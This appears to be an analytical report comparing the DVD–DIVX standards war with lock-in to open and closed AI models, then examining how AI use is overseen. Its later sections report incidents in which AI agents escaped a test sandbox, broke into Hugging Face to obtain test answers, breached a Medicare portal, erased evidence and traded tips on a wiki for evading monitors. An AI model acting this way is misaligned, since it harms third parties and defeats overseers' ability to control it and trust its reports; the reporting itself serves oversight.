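Dranove and Gandal (2003), in *The DVD vs. DIVX Standard War*, describe DIVX's failure against DVD. DIVX went on sale nationally in September 1998, about 18 months after DVD, and Circuit City discontinued it in June 1999. By then retailers had received at most 165,000 DIVX players and at least 1.9 million DVD players. There were 3,317 films and other titles on DVD but only 471 on DIVX, fewer than 100 of them exclusive to DIVX.

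Dranove and Gandal tested whether the announcement of DIVX slowed the adoption of DVD. They used monthly data on sales of DVD players to retailers from April 1997 to June 2000. Their regression controlled for the price of a player, the season, the studios that supported DVD and the share of the hundred biggest box-office films released on it. In the four months from the announcement to the end of 1997, sales were about 20% lower than those factors would predict.

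The estimate is imprecise. Its t-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) is −1.51, and economists usually look for about 2 in either direction. The data are consistent with anything from a fall of about 40% to a rise of about 7%. The estimate also comes from a single episode, so anything else unusual about that autumn could explain it.

Dranove and Gandal found firmer evidence of network effects. Each one-percentage-point increase in the share of the hundred biggest films released on DVD was associated with about 5% more sales of players. Studios also release more films on DVD when more people own players, so each affects the other. Dranove and Gandal tried to isolate the effect of films on player sales by using data on ownership of CD players, camcorders and video recorders, but they admit that this method is imperfect.

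DVD sales recovered from any effect the announcement had, and neither the launch of DIVX nor its end had a detectable effect on them. A market that tips easily should have been vulnerable to a scare in its first year, when few people owned players and several studios were undecided.

#### Did buyers reject the control?

Salon's *Revenge of the "early adopters"* (1998) describes a boycott that DVD enthusiasts organised online before DIVX went on sale. Some feared that DIVX would leave their new DVD players without films, a fear about standards that any rival format would have raised. Others resented paying for a disc that they could play only on the company's terms. A DIVX spokesman admitted that the idea of paying this way was foreign to everyone. Some also worried about privacy, since the company would know who had watched which film and when.

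But most of the protesters already owned the rival product, while Circuit City had designed DIVX for people who rented films. In its published answers to critics, Divx pointed out that Americans rented six films for every one they bought. A tape rental also lasts only a day or two, and the tape has to go back to the shop.

It is unclear from the sales figures how ordinary customers felt about DIVX. When Circuit City closed the business, its chief executive, Richard Sharp, said that most people who bought a DVD player in its stores had chosen one with DIVX (company statement reproduced in *New Obsolete Format*, jim, 1999). He had an obvious reason to blame somebody other than his customers for the failure. Two months earlier, Widescreen Review's *Divx Still Excites Circuit City* (1999) had reported a much lower share, 20 to 25% of the chain's DVD player sales in the winter quarter.

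Even the lower share is respectable for a feature that could add $100 to the price, although stores had a strong incentive to promote it. Buyers did not necessarily use DIVX, since the player also worked as an ordinary DVD player. Widescreen Review reported that between 50 and 90% of buyers had activated a DIVX account. By another count, customers had opened fewer than 17,000 accounts when 87,000 players had been sold in the last quarter of 1998, or about one account for every five players. If the second count is closer, most buyers did not use the controlled discs even though they already owned a player for them.

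DIVX had enough other problems to explain its failure. The Los Angeles Times' *Circuit City Ends Costly Venture Into Divx Video Format* reports that most retailers would not stock it because they did not want to enrich a competitor or confuse their customers. Warner and Sony's studios, which supplied about 40% of rental titles, refused to release films on it, and their parent companies had a financial stake in DVD. Video rental shops saw it as a threat to their income from late fees. An analyst quoted by Supermarket News thought Hollywood had turned away from DIVX to protect the rental business.

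Compatibility with DVD may also have hurt DIVX. A studio that released a film on DVD could reach the owners of both kinds of player, so it had little reason to make a DIVX version. By August 1998 Universal, Disney, Paramount and Fox, which had all signed up for DIVX, had committed to DVD as well. In a second paper, *Surviving a Standards War*, Gandal and Dranove argue that virtually every factor they examined counted against Circuit City.

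Dislike of DIVX's controls probably put off enthusiasts who might have recommended it, and may have kept some player owners from opening accounts. It is hard to show that the controls mattered more than that, because DIVX was also late, expensive and missing from most shops, and could have failed without them. Hundreds of millions of households later paid for streaming services, even though the seller can withdraw films at any time. These services were cheap and convenient, and did not require a special player.

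Studios wanted the control that DIVX provided. Several had held back from DVD because they feared piracy, and DIVX offered them stronger encryption. Customers paid extra for the player and accepted the restrictions, while much of the benefit went to the studios. Circuit City paid studios to take part, but it could not pay enough of the industry for long. Sound & Vision's *Last Rites for Divx, Clear Sailing for Open DVD* cites an estimate of $337 million for Circuit City's total loss.

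### How often do inferior standards last?

| Contest | Did the early leader win? | Was the winner worse? | What seems to have decided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| QWERTY and other keyboards | Yes | Perhaps slightly | Typists' training |
| Betamax and VHS | No | Probably not | Alliances, factories and playing time |
| Gas-cooled and light-water reactors | No | Unknown | Naval research and government support |
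| TCP/IP and OSI | Yes | No good evidence that it was | Free software that already worked |
| Two kinds of 56K modem | Neither won | Does not apply | An international standards body |
| DVD and DIVX | Yes | Probably not | A head start and the refusal of studios and shops |

None of these six cases clearly shows a worse standard beating a better one. We cannot use them to estimate how often that happens, though, because they were not chosen at random. Economists chose QWERTY and Betamax because they looked like mistakes, which should make lock-in seem more common than it is. There is also a bias in the other direction, because a technology that fails before anyone sells it leaves no sales figures and few defenders. The most complete lock-ins may therefore be ones nobody has studied. David warned that his story could not show how much of the world works this way.

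The evidence suggests that buyers escape bad standards fairly easily when they replace a product every few years and can see which one is better. Switching is harder with reactors, which last for decades, and with internet addresses, where one user gains little by moving before the rest. In those cases an early choice can persist for thirty years or more, whether or not it was a good one.

A much better successor can replace even a dominant standard. When DVD arrived, well over 70% of American households owned a video recorder, nearly all of them VHS, and by 2002 they had bought more than 12 million DVD players. DVD had a sharper picture, and its backers had agreed on one format before they started selling it. Households could also keep their old recorders, so nobody had to give up their tapes to switch.

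These studies compared standards on market share, price, picture quality or typing speed. They did not examine whether anyone could inspect a product in use, repair it after the sale or withdraw it, and a standard could do well on every commercial measure while making all three impossible. DIVX is the one product here that its seller could withdraw completely, whereas DVDs from the same years still play. Circuit City announced that every DIVX disc would stop playing after 30 June 2001, including discs that customers had paid extra to watch without limit, and offered those customers refunds.

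## Is AI locking in to open or closed models?

AI users could become locked in to a family of models, such as Alibaba's Qwen or Meta's Llama, to the country whose companies supply the models, or to open or closed release itself. A company that switches from one Chinese open-weight model to another every few months doesn't depend on a single family, but it still depends on China and on open weights. Later oversight depends mainly on whether users can still move between open and closed models, but the most detailed data cover only open models.

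### From Mistral to Llama to Qwen

In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 open-weight language models from November 2023 to March 2026. Most of their figures come from Hugging Face, which records each model's downloads. They also counted derivatives, using a tag where the maker names the original model. They excluded derivatives with five or fewer downloads and copies merely repackaged to run on a personal computer.

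The model family with the most new derivatives changed twice. Models from the French company Mistral accounted for 57% of new derivatives in December 2023. Llama peaked at 44% in August 2024 and had fallen to 11% by February 2026. Qwen rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026.

The leading region changed too. Europe's share of new derivatives fell from 58% in January 2024 to 4% in February 2026, while China's rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70%. Chinese models passed American ones in total downloads in the summer of 2025, and by March 2026 they had 1.15 billion downloads, compared with 723 million for American models.

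Hosted use shifted even faster. OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests on to any of several hundred models, measures use in tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. Meta's share of open-model tokens on OpenRouter fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August. The figures cover only the ten most-used open models each month, so some customers may still have been using Meta's Llama models. DeepSeek's share fell from 75.6% in June 2025 to 31.1% in January 2026, when a model that Xiaomi had released only the month before had 27.2%.

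*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) uses Hugging Face's own records for 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40 to 60% of downloads until late 2022, but by 2025, developers outside the top twenty accounted for more than half.

Longpre and colleagues found a much smaller Chinese lead than Lambert and Brand did. Among models less than a year old in August 2025, Chinese ones had 17.1% of downloads and American ones 15.8%. More than half of the downloads went to models from unaffiliated individuals and from international or online groups. The findings probably differ because Lambert and Brand followed language models from well-known organisations, whereas Longpre and colleagues included image generators, speech models and all other uploaded models.

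Qwen has kept growing since. Hugging Face's August 2026 report, as quoted by Constellation Research, counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen models, 4.7 times as many as for Llama. People added 180 to 210 a day through the first seven months of the year, or about 40,000 in total, which is more than a quarter of all Qwen derivatives.

Alibaba's own figures are higher. Rai (2026) reports in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* that the company claims more than 300,000 derivatives and 3 billion downloads in six months. Hugging Face recorded about 2 billion Qwen downloads in 2026. CCPIT, China's trade promotion council, explains that Alibaba also counts downloads from other platforms, but it describes the 3 billion as a cumulative total, so the period the number covers is uncertain.

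### Why downloads are a poor measure of use

Suppose a company's testing system fetches a small model 1,000 times a day for a year, and no customer ever uses it. Lambert and Brand's method counts every request for the file, which gives 365,000 downloads. Longpre and colleagues count one download per user per day, which gives 365. If a cloud firm instead downloads a large model once and runs it for a million customers, both methods count one download.

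Automatic traffic of this kind is common. Longpre and colleagues mention vLLM, a popular program for running models, whose tests automatically download an old Meta model that hardly anyone uses. To remove such traffic, they count a download only if it happens within a year of the model's creation. This filter is sensible for measuring popularity, but it makes their data less useful for detecting lock-in, because a firm that stays on the same model for three years drops out of the count after the first.

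About three-quarters of the downloads in *The ATOM Report* were of models with fewer than 10 billion weights, but the models most likely to have dangerous capabilities are usually much larger. Among models with more than 250 billion weights, DeepSeek led with 47% of downloads.

A derivative is better evidence of commitment because someone had to make it, but few people may use it. theCUBE Research reports that 85.6% of models in public repositories have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and that 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of all downloads.

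Open models rank differently again by spending. The investment firm Menlo Ventures commissioned a survey of about 400 decision-makers at American companies in September 2026. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026) reports that 61% of these companies' spending on open models went to Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot, 15% to DeepSeek, 11% to Z.ai's GLM, 7% to Llama and 3% to Qwen. Qwen can dominate derivative models and still earn little because people who adapt a small model and run it on their own machines don't pay anyone for it.

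### How use and spending divide between open and closed

The best market-wide figures for 2026 come from Menlo Ventures' survey and from two companies whose software routes requests to many models. Menlo's *2026* (2026) puts open models at 19% of companies' use but 4% of their spending. Databricks, which sells data and AI software, publishes an index based on traffic from more than 10,000 organisations, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA en entreprise* (2026). The recent Databricks figures in the table come from Blake's *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (2026).

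Vercel, which hosts web applications, publishes a similar index. The table's spring and early summer figures come from Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026), the August figures from Vaughan-Nichols's *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026), and the latest figures from heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026).

| Whose use | Month | Open share of tokens | Open share of spending | Reported by |
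|---|---|---|---|---|
| American companies | September 2025 | 11% | 6% | 岳 |
| American companies | September 2026 | 19% | 4% | Menlo Ventures |
| Databricks customers | July 2026 | 7.3% | – | Blake |
| Databricks customers | November 2026 | 30.9% | – | Blake |
| Vercel customers | April 2026 | 11% | – | Vercel |
| Vercel customers | June 2026 | 29% | Under 4% | Vercel |
| Vercel customers | August 2026 | 56% | 14% | Vaughan-Nichols |
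| Vercel customers | October 2026 | Over 70% | – | heise online |

Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so it has an interest in reporting that money goes to closed models. But prices account for the result. Open models cost companies an average of $0.13 per million tokens and closed models about $0.70. If open models handle 19% of tokens at those prices, they should receive about 4% of the money, as the survey found. Open models' share of spending can therefore fall while their use grows rapidly.

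The figures from routing services overstate how easily the average company switches models, because companies that have installed a router are already set up to switch, and a few heavy users can dominate the totals. In June, open models handled 29% of Vercel's tokens, but only about one in eight of its enterprise customers used one in production, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026). DeepSeek accounted for more than three-quarters of the open tokens. *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026) reports that most of the executives interviewed were still experimenting, and describes open models as "far from the norm" in large companies.

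None of these sources covers people who run a model on their own computer, or the hundreds of millions who use a chatbot directly, nearly all of them on closed models. Nobody has a reliable figure for the open share of all AI use.

### What does it cost to change models?

Developers tune their prompts to a particular model, often by trial and error. They also write evaluations, which test whether the product does its job and tend to focus on the current model's faults. When they switch models, they have to revise the prompts, find the new model's faults and write tests for them.

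Agents make it harder to switch models. An agent is software in which a model carries out a task over many steps, calling on other programs. The code around the model depends on details such as how the model requests a tool and when it stops to ask a person. Agents sent 79% of OpenRouter's tokens in November 2026, up from 19% in December 2025, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026).

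Closed developers may also hide some of a model's reasoning. Some send it to the customer encrypted, and the customer's software returns it with the next request so that the model can continue where it left off. A rival's model cannot read it, so a customer who switches mid-task loses that reasoning. This affects only tasks in progress, and most tasks are short.

Training a model further ties a deployer more closely to it, because the changes apply only to that model's weights. The deployer can reuse its training examples on another model but has to pay for the training again. Few deployers do this so far. 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026) reports from Menlo's survey that 10% of AI developers train models further, up from 6% in 2025, and that 91% of those rely on an outside partner. Cursor, for example, trained its coding model by fine-tuning a large Chinese one.

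However, most hosts now accept requests in much the same format, so the first step in switching can be as simple as changing an address and a model's name. Routing services also handle the accounts and billing. They resemble the converter in Arthur's model, but they translate only the request format. A prompt that someone spent months adjusting for Claude may still work badly on DeepSeek.

Whether switching saves money depends heavily on volume. Suppose that revising the prompts and tests costs $30,000 and that both models need the same number of tokens for the same job. At the average prices in Menlo's survey, a deployer that uses 10 billion tokens a month would save $5,700 a month by moving to an open model and recover the switching cost in a little over five months. A deployer that uses a trillion tokens a month would recover it in less than two days. This would explain why so much of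 Vercel's volume moved even though so few of its customers did.

Customers change models often. Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release*, reports from Vercel's data that a model has a half-life of six weeks. If a model kept losing traffic at that rate, it would have about 5% left after half a year. This shows that few of Vercel's customers are tied to a particular version. The half-life is weaker evidence about whether they are tied to a model family, or to open or closed models, because a customer who moves from one Claude model to the next shortens it without leaving Anthropic.

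### When does a developer choose to open its model?

Switching costs also affect what developers do. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) study this in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* with a two-period model. In the first period, a single developer (the incumbent) sells access to an AI model. It chooses a high or low fee and how open to make the AI model. Openness is a matter of degree and includes documentation and tools as well as weights. A deployer then decides how much effort to spend adapting the AI model to its product. In the second period, a rival offers another AI model at the low fee, and the deployer stays or switches.

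Openness makes the incumbent's AI model cheaper to adapt, so the deployer uses it more and pays more in fees. But tools and knowledge that are public also make the rival's model cheaper to adapt. What holds the deployer back is experience that is useful only with the incumbent's model. With both developers charging the low fee in the second period, the deployer stays if

*kQ* ≥ *η*.

Here *Q* is how much effort the deployer made in the first period, *k* is how strongly that experience lowers the later cost of adapting the same model, and *η* is the incumbent's openness in the first period. The incumbent then has three strategies worth considering:

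- **Harvest:** charge the high fee, open the model fully and let the deployer leave.
- **Defend:** charge the high fee and restrict openness enough to make the deployer stay.
- **Dominate:** charge the low fee so that the deployer gains a lot of experience, which lets the incumbent be more open without losing it.

The best choice depends on *k*. The table applies Xu and colleagues' formulas to one of their examples, in which the deployer earns 5 per unit of use, the fee is 2.5 or 0.5, and openness can go up to 1.5.

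| *k* | Best strategy | Fee in period 1 | Openness in period 1 | Effort in period 1 | Effort in period 2 | Incumbent's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.5 | 3.1 | 14.1 | 7.8 |
| 0.20 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.33 | 1.7 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| 0.26 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.41 | 5.4 | 13.6 | 9.5 |

As experience becomes harder to transfer, the incumbent first makes its model much less open, then opens it again. The incumbent keeps the deployer under both Defend and Dominate, but its model is mostly closed under Defend and mostly open under Dominate. Lock-in to a model family therefore does not determine how open that family will be.

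#### The openness trap

Suppose a government requires full openness when *k* is 0.26. Openness rises only from 1.41 to 1.5, but that is enough for the deployer to leave in the second period. The incumbent then has no reason to charge a low fee in the first period, so it charges 2.5 instead of 0.5. The deployer's effort falls from 5.4 to 3.1 in the first period and rises from 13.6 to 14.1 in the second. The total benefit to developers, deployer and consumers falls from 158.7 to 154.2. Xu and colleagues call such a loss an openness trap.

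In this example, the analysis finds the trap only in a narrow range of *k*, from about 0.257 to about 0.267, above which its assumptions no longer hold. If the incumbent would otherwise have chosen Defend, the same law always increases the total benefit. The trap can also disappear when some of the deployer's experience carries over to the rival's model. The total leaves out any effect on safety, which Xu and colleagues say a full assessment would have to include.

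Subsidies can also backfire because developers can change their fees and openness in response, whereas the technologies in Arthur's model have no owners who could do so. In Xu and colleagues' model, a small subsidy for deployers may lead an incumbent to switch from Dominate to Defend, raising its fee by more than the subsidy and making its model less open.

A weakness of the analysis is that it assumes the incumbent controls the price of its model, however open the model is. Once a company has published weights under a permissive licence, any cloud firm can run them and charge less, so the company would struggle to charge a high fee for a fully open model. Harvest is more realistic when a licence restricts competing hosts.

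Determining which strategy fits a real developer requires an estimate of *k*. Xu and colleagues suggest estimating it by giving teams different amounts of experience with one model, then comparing the resources they need to adapt that model and a rival to new tasks.

### How Meta and OpenAI changed course

Developers have reversed their release strategies within a year or two. Meta published the weights of its Llama models through 2025. On 8 April 2026 it introduced Muse Spark, which people could use through Meta's apps or as a service but could not download. Rai reports that by August Meta had also released a new open model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) also says that a major American lab returned to open weights that summer.

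OpenAI moved in the other direction on 5 August 2025, when it released two open-weight models called gpt-oss while keeping its strongest models closed. The larger one had 37.8 million downloads by late May 2026, six times as many as the next model in its size class. OpenAI had not published the weights of a large language model since GPT-2 in 2019, so it had almost no community of open-model users to build on.

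Muse Spark resembles a case of Defend, in which a developer restricts openness to stop its customers from leaving, but something else, such as the cost of training, may explain Meta's change better. Llama had dropped out of OpenRouter's top ten eight months before Muse Spark, so Meta had few hosted users left to defend there. Xu and colleagues warn that differences in capability or marketing can produce the same pattern as their strategies.

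When Meta stopped publishing new versions of Llama, deployers who had built on it could keep the version they had or move to another open family. Many had already chosen Qwen. When one developer closes its models, its users do not have to adopt closed ones as long as other developers still publish weights.

### Do the tests show lock-in?

#### To a family of models

Mistral and Llama each lost the lead in new derivatives within about a year of its peak. If either family had locked in its users, most new adopters would have stayed with it when something better appeared. Among hosted models, the lead has kept changing since. According to Tunguz, an investor who analysed OpenRouter's data, MiniMax and Kimi overtook DeepSeek, the early leader, and then new models from Xiaomi, Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek changed the order again.

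Qwen could be different because it has accounted for at least 40% of new derivatives since May 2025, and developers keep making them between launches. Rai describes a cycle in which more developers make more derivatives, which attract more users. In Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, Lambert estimates that Qwen's advantage in downloads "will take year(s) to unwind".

Increasing returns could plausibly explain this growth, but so could the good models in many sizes that Alibaba released throughout the period. Qwen's advantage also doesn't extend to the largest models, where DeepSeek is ahead, or to American companies, which spend twenty times as much on Kimi as on Qwen. If Qwen has locked anyone in, it is probably people who adapt small models.

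Older model families keep some users. Llama and Google's Gemma each held about 10% of new derivative models through a year in which their developers released little. Habit, existing tools or a preference for an American supplier may have kept these adopters, who were evidently not just following the newest model.

#### To a supplying country

China's lead in open models looks more durable than any one company's. Kimi, DeepSeek, GLM and Qwen take business from one another, but Chinese models together receive 89% of what American companies spend on open models.

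A simpler explanation than lock-in is that Chinese models have been the best open models available. On two public comparisons that Lambert and Brand consulted, Chinese models took the lead around the end of 2024, more than half a year before they led in total downloads. This pattern would also appear if adopters were just choosing the better product. When OpenAI offered a strong model in a size that few others covered, people downloaded it in large numbers even though it was American. A clearer test will come if an American or European developer has the best open models in most sizes for a year. If adopters still prefer Chinese models then, lock-in becomes the better explanation.

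#### To open or closed release

Open models' share of Vercel's tokens rose from 11% to over 70% in about six months, which is strong evidence that those customers were not locked in to closed models. Across American companies, many of which don't use a router, the open share rose only from 11% to 19% in a year. Switching costs could explain the difference, but so could different needs, since a large company may be slower to trust a cheap model with important work.

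Use has also split between open and closed models by task and price, rather than converging on one type. Many firms send bulk work to a cheap open model and hard problems to an expensive closed one, which keeps both options available. Arthur's model predicts this kind of split when converters between technologies work well and users have different preferences.

In the summer of 2026, the United States briefly banned overseas access to Anthropic's Fable 5. The ban could provide a better test of lock-in because it forced some users to leave for reasons unrelated to the model's quality. Open models rose from 28.4% of Vercel's tokens on 24 June to 62% on 22 August. But prices and the choice of models were also changing, and the figures do not separate overseas customers from American ones. If Anthropic or a routing service published separate figures for the two groups, they would show whether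 the users who left came back after the ban ended.

Money might lock in closed models even if deployers can switch easily. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google received 69% of what companies spent on using AI in 2026, up from 50% in 2025, and they can spend that revenue on training better models. Adopters would then make closed models more attractive by paying for them, rather than just by using them as in Arthur's model. This would not guarantee any one company's position, since Google's share of company spending on direct access to models fell from 21% to 9% in the same year. The case is stronger for closed models as a group, because open developers receive so little of the money and have to fund training through other businesses, investors or public support.

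## Who can see what a model can do and how it is used?

Many companies now send bulk work to open models and hard problems to closed ones, so anyone overseeing AI has to keep track of both. Overseers need to know how people use a model and what it can do, including tasks nobody has given it yet. Closed release makes use easier to monitor, but outsiders can inspect the model itself more easily when it is released openly.

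Both advantages can be wasted. In 2026 OpenAI had records of its own models breaking into other organisations' computers, but in several cases it took months to find those records. Researchers who have a model's weights increasingly have to study it without knowing what data it was trained on.

### How a closed developer monitors its users

Each request to a closed model carries a login or key that identifies the customer's account, so the developer can store the request and the answer with that account. Automatic filters, often small models trained for the purpose, score this traffic for signs of misuse, and staff review what the filters flag. Investigators can then search for other accounts with the same payment card, network address or habits, since people who expect a ban may open several.

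According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company's investigators also use public sources and information from partners. They identify who is behind the activity when the evidence allows. They ban the accounts involved and use what they learn to strengthen the safeguards.

Anthropic has published a study of 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matched what each account had done to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and recorded 13,873 actions, or about 17 per account, according to Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks*. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reports that the most common use was writing malware, which about 560 of the accounts (67.3%) did. Anthropic also concluded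 that attackers were using AI in the later and more complex stages of their operations.

Nobody could compile a study like this for a model that attackers run on their own machines. But the study covers only the 832 accounts that Anthropic knew enough about to analyse, so it probably under-represents attackers who left few traces, and it omits those Anthropic never caught.

A broader report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They included state surveillance, influence campaigns, fraud, conventional weapons development, and misuse of Claude in biology. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* describes the cyberattacks as cheaper rather than new. Anthropic banned the accounts in every case and shared intelligence with authorities and other companies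 where it thought this appropriate.

Only one of the cases involved Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos. It was a case of illicit distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's answers. The safeguards on the strongest models may work well, or the people who misuse them may be better at hiding it. Outsiders cannot tell which, because only Anthropic has the records.

### What OpenAI found late

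Developers set up these systems to watch customers, but some of the most serious incidents of 2026 came from models OpenAI was still training or testing on its own computers.

In July, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can carry out complicated cyberattacks. OpenAI (2026) explains that it had left off the filters it uses for customers because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. The models had no direct access to the internet, but they could install software through an intermediary server. They found a previously unknown flaw in that server and used it to work their way to a machine with internet access. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its systems to get them. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

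Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and reported on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). At the time, it did not know which model was responsible, or even whether the model was open or closed. OpenAI announced on 21 July that the models were its own. In a later technical report, OpenAI concluded that its production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. OpenAI therefore had suitable monitoring but had not applied it to its least restricted models.

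#### The Medicare breach

A less damaging incident in June took much longer to come to light. An OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It read parts of the server's program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

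Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament:

| What happened | Date (Australian time) | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| The agent broke into the portal | 19 June | – |
| OpenAI had recorded the breach internally | By 12 August | Up to 54 |
| OpenAI emailed the agency that runs Medicare | 10 September | At least 29 |
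| The Prime Minister's office learned of it | About 19 September | 9 |

OpenAI discovered that its agent had breached a Medicare portal when it reviewed billions of training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face attack, although the evidence had been in its files since June. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the company says it delayed telling the agencies because it wanted to give them a detailed account at the end of its investigation, and accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Its email went to an agency inbox for tips from the public, which staff checked once a day.

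OpenAI did not publicise the breach until Australia's prime minister had told reporters about it (Smalley, *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*, 2026). The company apologised for both the access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (OpenAI, 2026).

The delay was typical of the 19 cases that Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counts on the company's disclosure page by mid-October. Most had happened in May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. In one, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission, and a second model grading the agent's work did not consistently flag it. OpenAI says it has since extended its monitoring for misbehaviour to all its reinforcement learning (training by reward) and all its evaluations.

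### What outsiders could see of OpenAI's agents

OpenAI's agents left traces on other people's websites, and several groups of researchers found them without the company's help. Nolan (2026) reports in *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* that Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, discovered attacks on another Australian government site, an American data platform and a university library. Transluce found strong evidence of such activity as early as March, two months before the earliest signs OpenAI had reported. It also found some evidence that the activity continued until at least 16 September, four weeks after OpenAI announced stricter controls.

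Other researchers discovered that AI agents had made more than 15,000 edits to a German wiki, where they exchanged tips on cheating, hacking and avoiding human monitors. Fortune (2026) reports that about half the accounts had names referring to OpenAI, and that the activity stopped abruptly after visitors using web addresses linked to OpenAI viewed the site. *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* (Collins, 2026) reports that the company kept the episode to itself for weeks.

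These investigations show that a closed developer does not fully control what the public learns. But the researchers could study only the traces the agents had left in public. Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics company, used public data to link OpenAI's agents to 55 websites, including those of the FBI and the Mayo Clinic. Most of the data the agents collected was public. Asymmetric could not determine whether the agents had also reached anything sensitive, because they had erased some of the evidence. OpenAI replied that much of the activity was routine research using public information. OpenAI's own records could probably show whether the agents reached anything sensitive.

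OpenAI did admit outside investigators after the Hugging Face attack, including METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR (2026) took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for its experiments. OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the Medicare breach by a week, as well as everything Transluce later traced to the spring. OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies were also out of scope. METR could therefore examine how the models behaved during the attack, but not why OpenAI had missed earlier incidents.

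### What can people learn from the weights?

Researchers who download a model's weights can test it without asking anyone. The downloaded file also stays the same between tests, whereas a hosted model may change, sometimes without notice. A second laboratory that doubts a result can rerun the test on the same file with the same settings.

The security company CrowdStrike audited DeepSeek-R1 by running the weights itself, so that filters on a hosted service could not affect the answers. It published the results in November 2025, ten months after the model's release. In ordinary coding tasks, about 19% of the model's programs had severe security flaws. When CrowdStrike added to the prompt that the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet, a politically sensitive subject in China, the share rose to about 27%.

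Access to a model's weights also lets researchers examine its internal computations. In 2025, Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts to give harmful answers about unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned an open Qwen model on bad medical advice and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing an answer. By comparing the activations behind harmful and harmless answers, they found a pattern associated with the harmful ones. When they suppressed this pattern in versions of the model trained on other kinds of bad advice, those versions gave harmful answers much less often. A researcher who could only send requests to a hosted model could have observed the harmful answers but could not have run this experiment.

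Sometimes the main benefit of having a model's weights is that no provider can block a request. Hugging Face wanted to use AI models to reconstruct the July attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried leading hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers. Hugging Face then ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

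A closed developer's own staff can do all of this and more, since they have the weights, the training data and the records of use. They may also do it better. But their employer decides which questions they pursue and what they publish, while outsiders with the weights can investigate questions the developer would rather avoid.

Access to a model's weights does not guarantee that anyone will examine them. Large models need expensive hardware, and researchers have far too little time to study every model on Hugging Face. As with published source code, far more people could find flaws than try to.

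### Why fewer people know what models learned from

CrowdStrike could only guess why DeepSeek-R1 wrote worse code for Tibet. It may have been an unintended side effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules. Researchers with access to the training data could have looked for direct evidence. Such access would also let them check whether a developer had removed dangerous material, such as instructions for making pathogens, or whether a model had already seen the answers to a test.

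Information about the training data of downloaded models has become scarcer. Longpre and colleagues found that models with disclosed and available training data received 79.3% of downloads in 2022 but 39% in 2025. In 2025, for the first time, people downloaded open-weight models without such disclosure more often than models that meet the Open Source Initiative's definition. Trained annotators recorded the data sources and other features of 2,875 heavily downloaded models, which account for about half of all downloads in the study.

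The figures describe what people download, so they could fall even if no developer became more secretive. Before late 2022, most downloads were of small models that sort or compare text and images. They had 217 million weights on average, and many were trained on well-known public datasets. People have since moved to much larger models that generate text and images. The developers of these models face copyright lawsuits and strong competition, which give them more reason to keep their data private. Some of the decline probably reflects a change in which models people want. Either way, an auditor today is more likely to face a popular model whose training data is undisclosed.

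Missing information about a base model also limits what anyone can know about the versions built on it, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out soon after the US government began reviewing open models in late 2023. Someone who fine-tunes Qwen can publish every training example they used and still leave most of the model's training unexplained.

### What private copies hide

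Once people run a model on their own machines, its developer no longer sees their requests. CSET observed that overseers then have to rely on users to be open about what they are doing, and malicious users will not be. Several partial sources of information remain:

| Source | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud hosts' records | Requests and accounts on their servers | Use of the same model anywhere else |
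| Download records | Which models people fetch, and when | What they do with them, and copies they pass on |
| Pages on hosting sites | Who published a derivative, and often what it came from | Derivatives that nobody published |
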